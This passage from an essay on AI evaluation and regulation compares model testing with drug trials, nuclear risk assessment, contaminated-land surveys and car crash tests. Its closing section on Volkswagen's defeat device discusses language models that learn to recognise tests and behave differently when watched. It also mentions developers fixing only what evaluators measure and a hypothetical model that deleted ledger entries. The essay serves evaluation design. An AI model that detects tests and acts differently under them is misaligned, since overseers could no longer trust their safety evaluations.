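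The other objection is that only the richest companies could afford to comply. Marcus himself raised this danger at the Senate hearing. Al-Qareh would instead make developers liable for the harm they cause and require them to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers' models. This would work best for harms a company could pay for. A developer whose model helped start an epidemic could go bankrupt long before it had compensated all the victims.

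Supporters can partly answer the objection about delay. Drug trials are slow largely because a drug's effects on the body take time to appear, while evaluators can run a million conversations with a model much faster than doctors can follow 3,000 patients. A regulator could therefore require proof of safety without requiring ten years of testing. This answer is weaker for hazards that need trials with people, such as emotional dependence or the help a model gives novices in a laboratory.

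TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a faster system than the one used for medicines. An industry-funded standards body would review models for up to 30 days before release. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. The FDA also has 30 days for its first review of a drug, but that review only decides whether human trials may begin.

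Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the one that regulates aviation. According to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. Rofecoxib had been on sale in the United States for about a year when the FDA received the VIGOR results, so a regulator that could act only before release would have been too late to respond to them. But reversing the release of an AI model would not help if the developer had published its weights.

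## Comparison with nuclear plants, contaminated land and car crash tests

Doctors can learn how a drug affects people by giving it to more of them at each stage, but engineers cannot destroy hundreds of reactors to learn how nuclear plants fail, so they have to work out the possible accidents in advance. People who inspect contaminated land or crash-test cars look for hidden hazards in other ways. Each group has some advantages that AI evaluators may lack: an object that stays much the same, a known mechanism of harm, a long record of accidents, or a safe place to test.

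### Listed accidents and chains of failure

A nuclear plant must withstand a regulator's list of accidents, called design-basis accidents, without releasing dangerous amounts of radioactivity. The classic example is a sudden break in a large pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it will melt if the water stops. The designers calculate what would happen after the break, usually assuming that one safety component also fails. The plant passes this threshold test if, among other things, the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing stays below a set limit.

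Such a list gives no probabilities. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 estimate that 3,400 people could die if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. After polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

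Analysts can calculate such figures using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They start with an event that could begin an accident, list what might go right or wrong next, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the automatic emergency cooling fails one time in 100. This path leads to melted fuel once in a million years. Suppose also that a small valve sticks open once in 50 years, the operators fail to notice one time in 10, and in one in 10 of those cases they turn off the emergency water. That path leads to melted fuel once in 5,000 years, so it is 200 times more likely, although a stuck valve sounds less serious than a burst pipe.

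The *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975, applied this method to two American plants. Its analysts treated every failure as possible, assigned each a probability, and looked for the paths that contributed most to the risk. They found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused a relief valve to open, and it then failed to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency water that had started automatically, because another instrument misled them. About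 half of the reactor's core melted, although little radioactivity reached the public.

The commission found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid too little attention to leaks of this size when it licensed plants. It described a "preoccupation" with large breaks in a chapter on *Attitudes and Practices*. Regulators and companies had come to believe that if a plant could control a large break, they didn't need to worry about smaller accidents. But a large break happens so fast that machines have to respond, while a small leak can develop slowly and leave people time to make mistakes. Small leaks are therefore the harder test for operators, and a plant whose machines can control a large break has not necessarily passed it.

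The people involved had more warning than the list of accidents suggests. In 1977, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the leak in time. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy for licensing reactors.

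### The dispute over the numbers

The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified the right kind of accident, but its probabilities were much less convincing. The NRC commissioned an outside review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to an NRC document on the review, the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979, ten weeks before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

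Others thought the study had exaggerated the danger. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed that the error ranges were too narrow, by a factor of 13. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, later argued that plant risk assessments understated the danger because they underestimated workers' errors and assumed reactor vessels could not fail.

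PRA can be useful even when its numbers are poor, because analysts can use it to compare accidents. In the valve and pipe example, an error of a factor of 13 in either path would not change which was more likely. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, said on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had commended the method. Errors in the structure of the analysis are more serious. For example, operators who have misread the valve are more likely to turn off the water, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent makes the accident seem rarer than it is. Analysts can also leave out a path.

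After Three Mile Island, regulators kept the requirement that plants withstand a list of design-basis accidents. The NRC now also uses PRA alongside engineering judgement. Using both is reasonable because the list gives designers a definite standard to meet, and PRA can show what the list leaves out.

Like nuclear analysts, AI evaluators have to prepare for severe accidents with few precedents. But nuclear analysts have one main mechanism of harm to trace, overheated fuel, and long records of how often pumps and valves fail. A plant also changes slowly, whereas developers may replace a language model within months, and no one has failure rates for its parts. Analysts can still look for dangerous combinations in the system around a model without assigning probabilities, as in STPA. Multiplying probabilities would be riskier than in a nuclear plant because a model, unlike a valve, may try another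 route when it fails at one step.

### Searching contaminated land in stages

A company that wants to build on an old industrial site needs to know whether the ground contains dangerous chemicals. Drilling everywhere would be too expensive, so consultants work in stages. In the first stage, called Phase I in the United States, they study old maps, aerial photographs, permits and government records of spills. They also interview owners and neighbours, and walk around the site looking for signs such as stained soil or the vent pipe of a buried tank. They normally take no samples.

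If they find cause for concern, Phase II begins, in which a crew drills in the suspect places and sends soil and groundwater samples to a laboratory. If the results exceed the limits for the planned use, which are usually stricter for houses than for a car park, the crew drills more holes to find how far the contamination extends. Contractors then remove, treat or seal off the contamination, and take further samples to check their work.

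The first stage can save a lot of drilling. Suppose a two-hectare site has one round patch of solvent, five metres in radius. If the crew drills 50 holes on a square grid, 20 metres apart, the chance that one hits the patch is the patch's area divided by the area of a grid square, 79/400, or about 20%. To be certain of hitting it, they would need 400 holes, about seven metres apart. But if an old map shows that the centre of the patch lies within a particular square ten metres across, four holes are enough.

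The same approach fails when the records omit the contamination. Someone may have dumped waste illegally, a business may have closed before anyone kept records, or polluted groundwater may have flowed in from next door. Phase I then finds nothing suspicious, so nobody drills. Even complete records may not raise concern if a chemical is not on the list of substances to consider. PFAS are long-lasting chemicals found in some firefighting foams and non-stick coatings. A standard Phase I did not have to cover them until 2024, when the US Environmental Protection Agency classified two of them as hazardous substances under the federal clean-up law. Before then, a consultant could have known that firefighters had trained on a site for decades and still not reported PFAS as a problem.

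To measure how often Phase I misses contamination, researchers would have to drill at sites where it had raised no concern. Suppose that 30 of 100 sites are contaminated, and that Phase I flags 24 of these along with 20 clean sites. Drilling only at those 44 sites would miss the other six contaminated ones. If researchers also drilled at a random half of the remaining 56 sites, they would find three on average and estimate that Phase I had missed about six. A buyer has little reason to pay for this, because it mainly improves the method for future buyers.

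AI developers can divide their effort in a similar way, by running cheap automated tests on many topics and saving expensive trials with people for the most worrying ones. They could estimate how often the automated tests miss a hazard by also running trials on a few randomly chosen topics that those tests had cleared.

Land is easier to assess than a model in other respects. Contamination usually moves slowly, toxicologists understand the way many of the chemicals cause harm, and a careful crew can take samples without endangering the neighbours. An old factory may also have a century of records. A new model has no history, so the closest substitutes are incidents involving earlier models and a list of the jobs that customers plan to give it. For Marten, the hypothetical model that deleted ledger entries, that list would probably have included bookkeeping.

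### The small-overlap crash test

Car safety researchers have used a long record of real crashes to find gaps in their tests. Since 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, had rated cars by driving 40% of the front into a barrier. By 2012, nearly every new car did well in this test and in the government's, yet frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year. IIHS researchers studied real crashes involving cars with good ratings. In nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats, only a small part of the car's front had hit another vehicle, a tree or a pole.

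IIHS therefore designed a test in which 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. It first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, all rated good in the older test. In the new test, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). The parts of a car that crumple to absorb energy are mostly in the middle of the front, so the force bypassed them and sometimes pushed the wheel back into the driver's footwell. The Volkswagen CC lost a door. Volvo, whose S60 had the strongest structure, had been running similar tests since the late 1980s, so other manufacturers could have discovered the weakness much earlier.

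The dummy's sensors indicated a low risk of head, neck and chest injuries in all 11 cars, although people often suffer serious upper-body injuries in similar crashes. Real drivers differ in size and may sit out of position, so a near miss for a dummy could injure a person. IIHS engineers therefore also judge how the dummy moves, using film and greasepaint that marks whatever its head touches. AI evaluators could record near misses too, such as a harmful command that fails only because it times out.

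Manufacturers had a strong incentive to do better. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Business* (Cicchino, 2012) found that S60 sales at 158 dealers rose by 41%, from 267 in the week before IIHS published its results to 376 in the week after. Weekly sales vary, but total Volvo sales at these dealers rose by only 18%. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these earned good ratings afterwards.

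### The side nobody tested

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings.

| SUV | Do the two sides look alike? | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good |
| Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal |
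| Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor |

The RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side. The Forester and CX-5 also held up much worse on the passenger side, although their two sides looked the same. Their manufacturers had probably used stronger or thicker metal on the driver's side, a difference an inspector would not see.

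This does not mean that every manufacturer neglected passengers. The differences in the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be due to chance, and the Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly, since people often drive without a front passenger.

Results from the older 40% test make it more likely that testing had shaped the designs. When IIHS ran that test on the passenger side of the CR-V and RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many cars are sold worldwide, and countries where people drive on the left run the 40% test on the opposite side, so carmakers had a reason to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and until then it had rated only the driver's side.

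IIHS began to rate the passenger side in 2017. The next year, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to FenderBender (2018), and most vehicles now do. In 2022, IIHS added a dummy behind the driver to the 40% test because back-seat protection had lagged (IIHS, *About our tests*). In 2023, only one of seven midsize cars and none of five small pickups earned a good rating in the revised test (IIHS, *News releases*).

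Manufacturers' changes improved safety as well as scores. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars with good ratings were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than those of cars with poor ratings. The comparison covers all frontal crashes because federal data do not identify small-overlap ones. If small-overlap crashes cause about a quarter of these deaths and the rating makes no difference in other frontal crashes, drivers of cars with good ratings would be about half as likely to die in a small-overlap crash. However, IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and cars with good ratings may be safer for other reasons.

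AI developers face the same temptation to fix only what evaluators measure. Evaluators can respond as IIHS did, by occasionally testing for problems that are similar to those developers have just fixed but that earlier tests didn't cover.

Crash testers also have advantages that AI evaluators lack. They understand the mechanics of a crash, they can destroy one car and learn about thousands of nearly identical ones, and nobody gets hurt in the tests. IIHS buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot supply a specially prepared one. AI evaluators who work before release must rely on the version the developer gives them. They also have no equivalent of police crash reports, which researchers have used to study accidents involving cars that had passed the tests.

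### Volkswagen's emissions software

The RAV4's driver's side was as strong on the road as in the laboratory, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during tests. To certify a car's emissions, technicians run it on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this procedure and turned the emission controls fully on. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that the software's inputs, which included air pressure, "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

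In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles with such software, including Audis and Porsches, were sold in the United States. The oldest were from the 2009 model year, six years before the EPA accused the company.

*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two checks that regulators had on cars after production. Manufacturers had to test vehicles themselves, and the EPA tested a few dozen each year in its own laboratory. Neither check revealed a problem. The EPA had caught manufacturers using similar defeat devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973, so this kind of hazard was already known.

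Researchers discovered the problem by measuring the same pollutant on the road instead of on the rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, knew that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted much more on the road. It hired a team from West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars in the United States carrying portable instruments. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on the rollers. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a recall.

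A car that pollutes more on the road than in the test is not necessarily built to cheat. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly rural routes. As of September 2015, the ICCT had found other diesels that polluted too much on the road, but regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using a device to defeat emissions tests. An AI model may likewise do worse in real use because the work is harder than the test, even if it never detected the test.

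Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect emissions tests, and the company pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so threatening to punish developers for deliberate cheating would do less to prevent it. Investigators also cannot yet reliably find the rule a model uses to recognise tests by examining its weights. Emissions researchers could read the result from an instrument, while AI evaluators need a grader to recognise misbehaviour.

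AI evaluators can run a version of the road test by replaying real conversations, which a copy of GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish from live use. For hazards that rarely come up in ordinary conversations, they can change the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same. The EPA took a similar approach with cars. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, it told manufacturers that it might add tests to look for such software.
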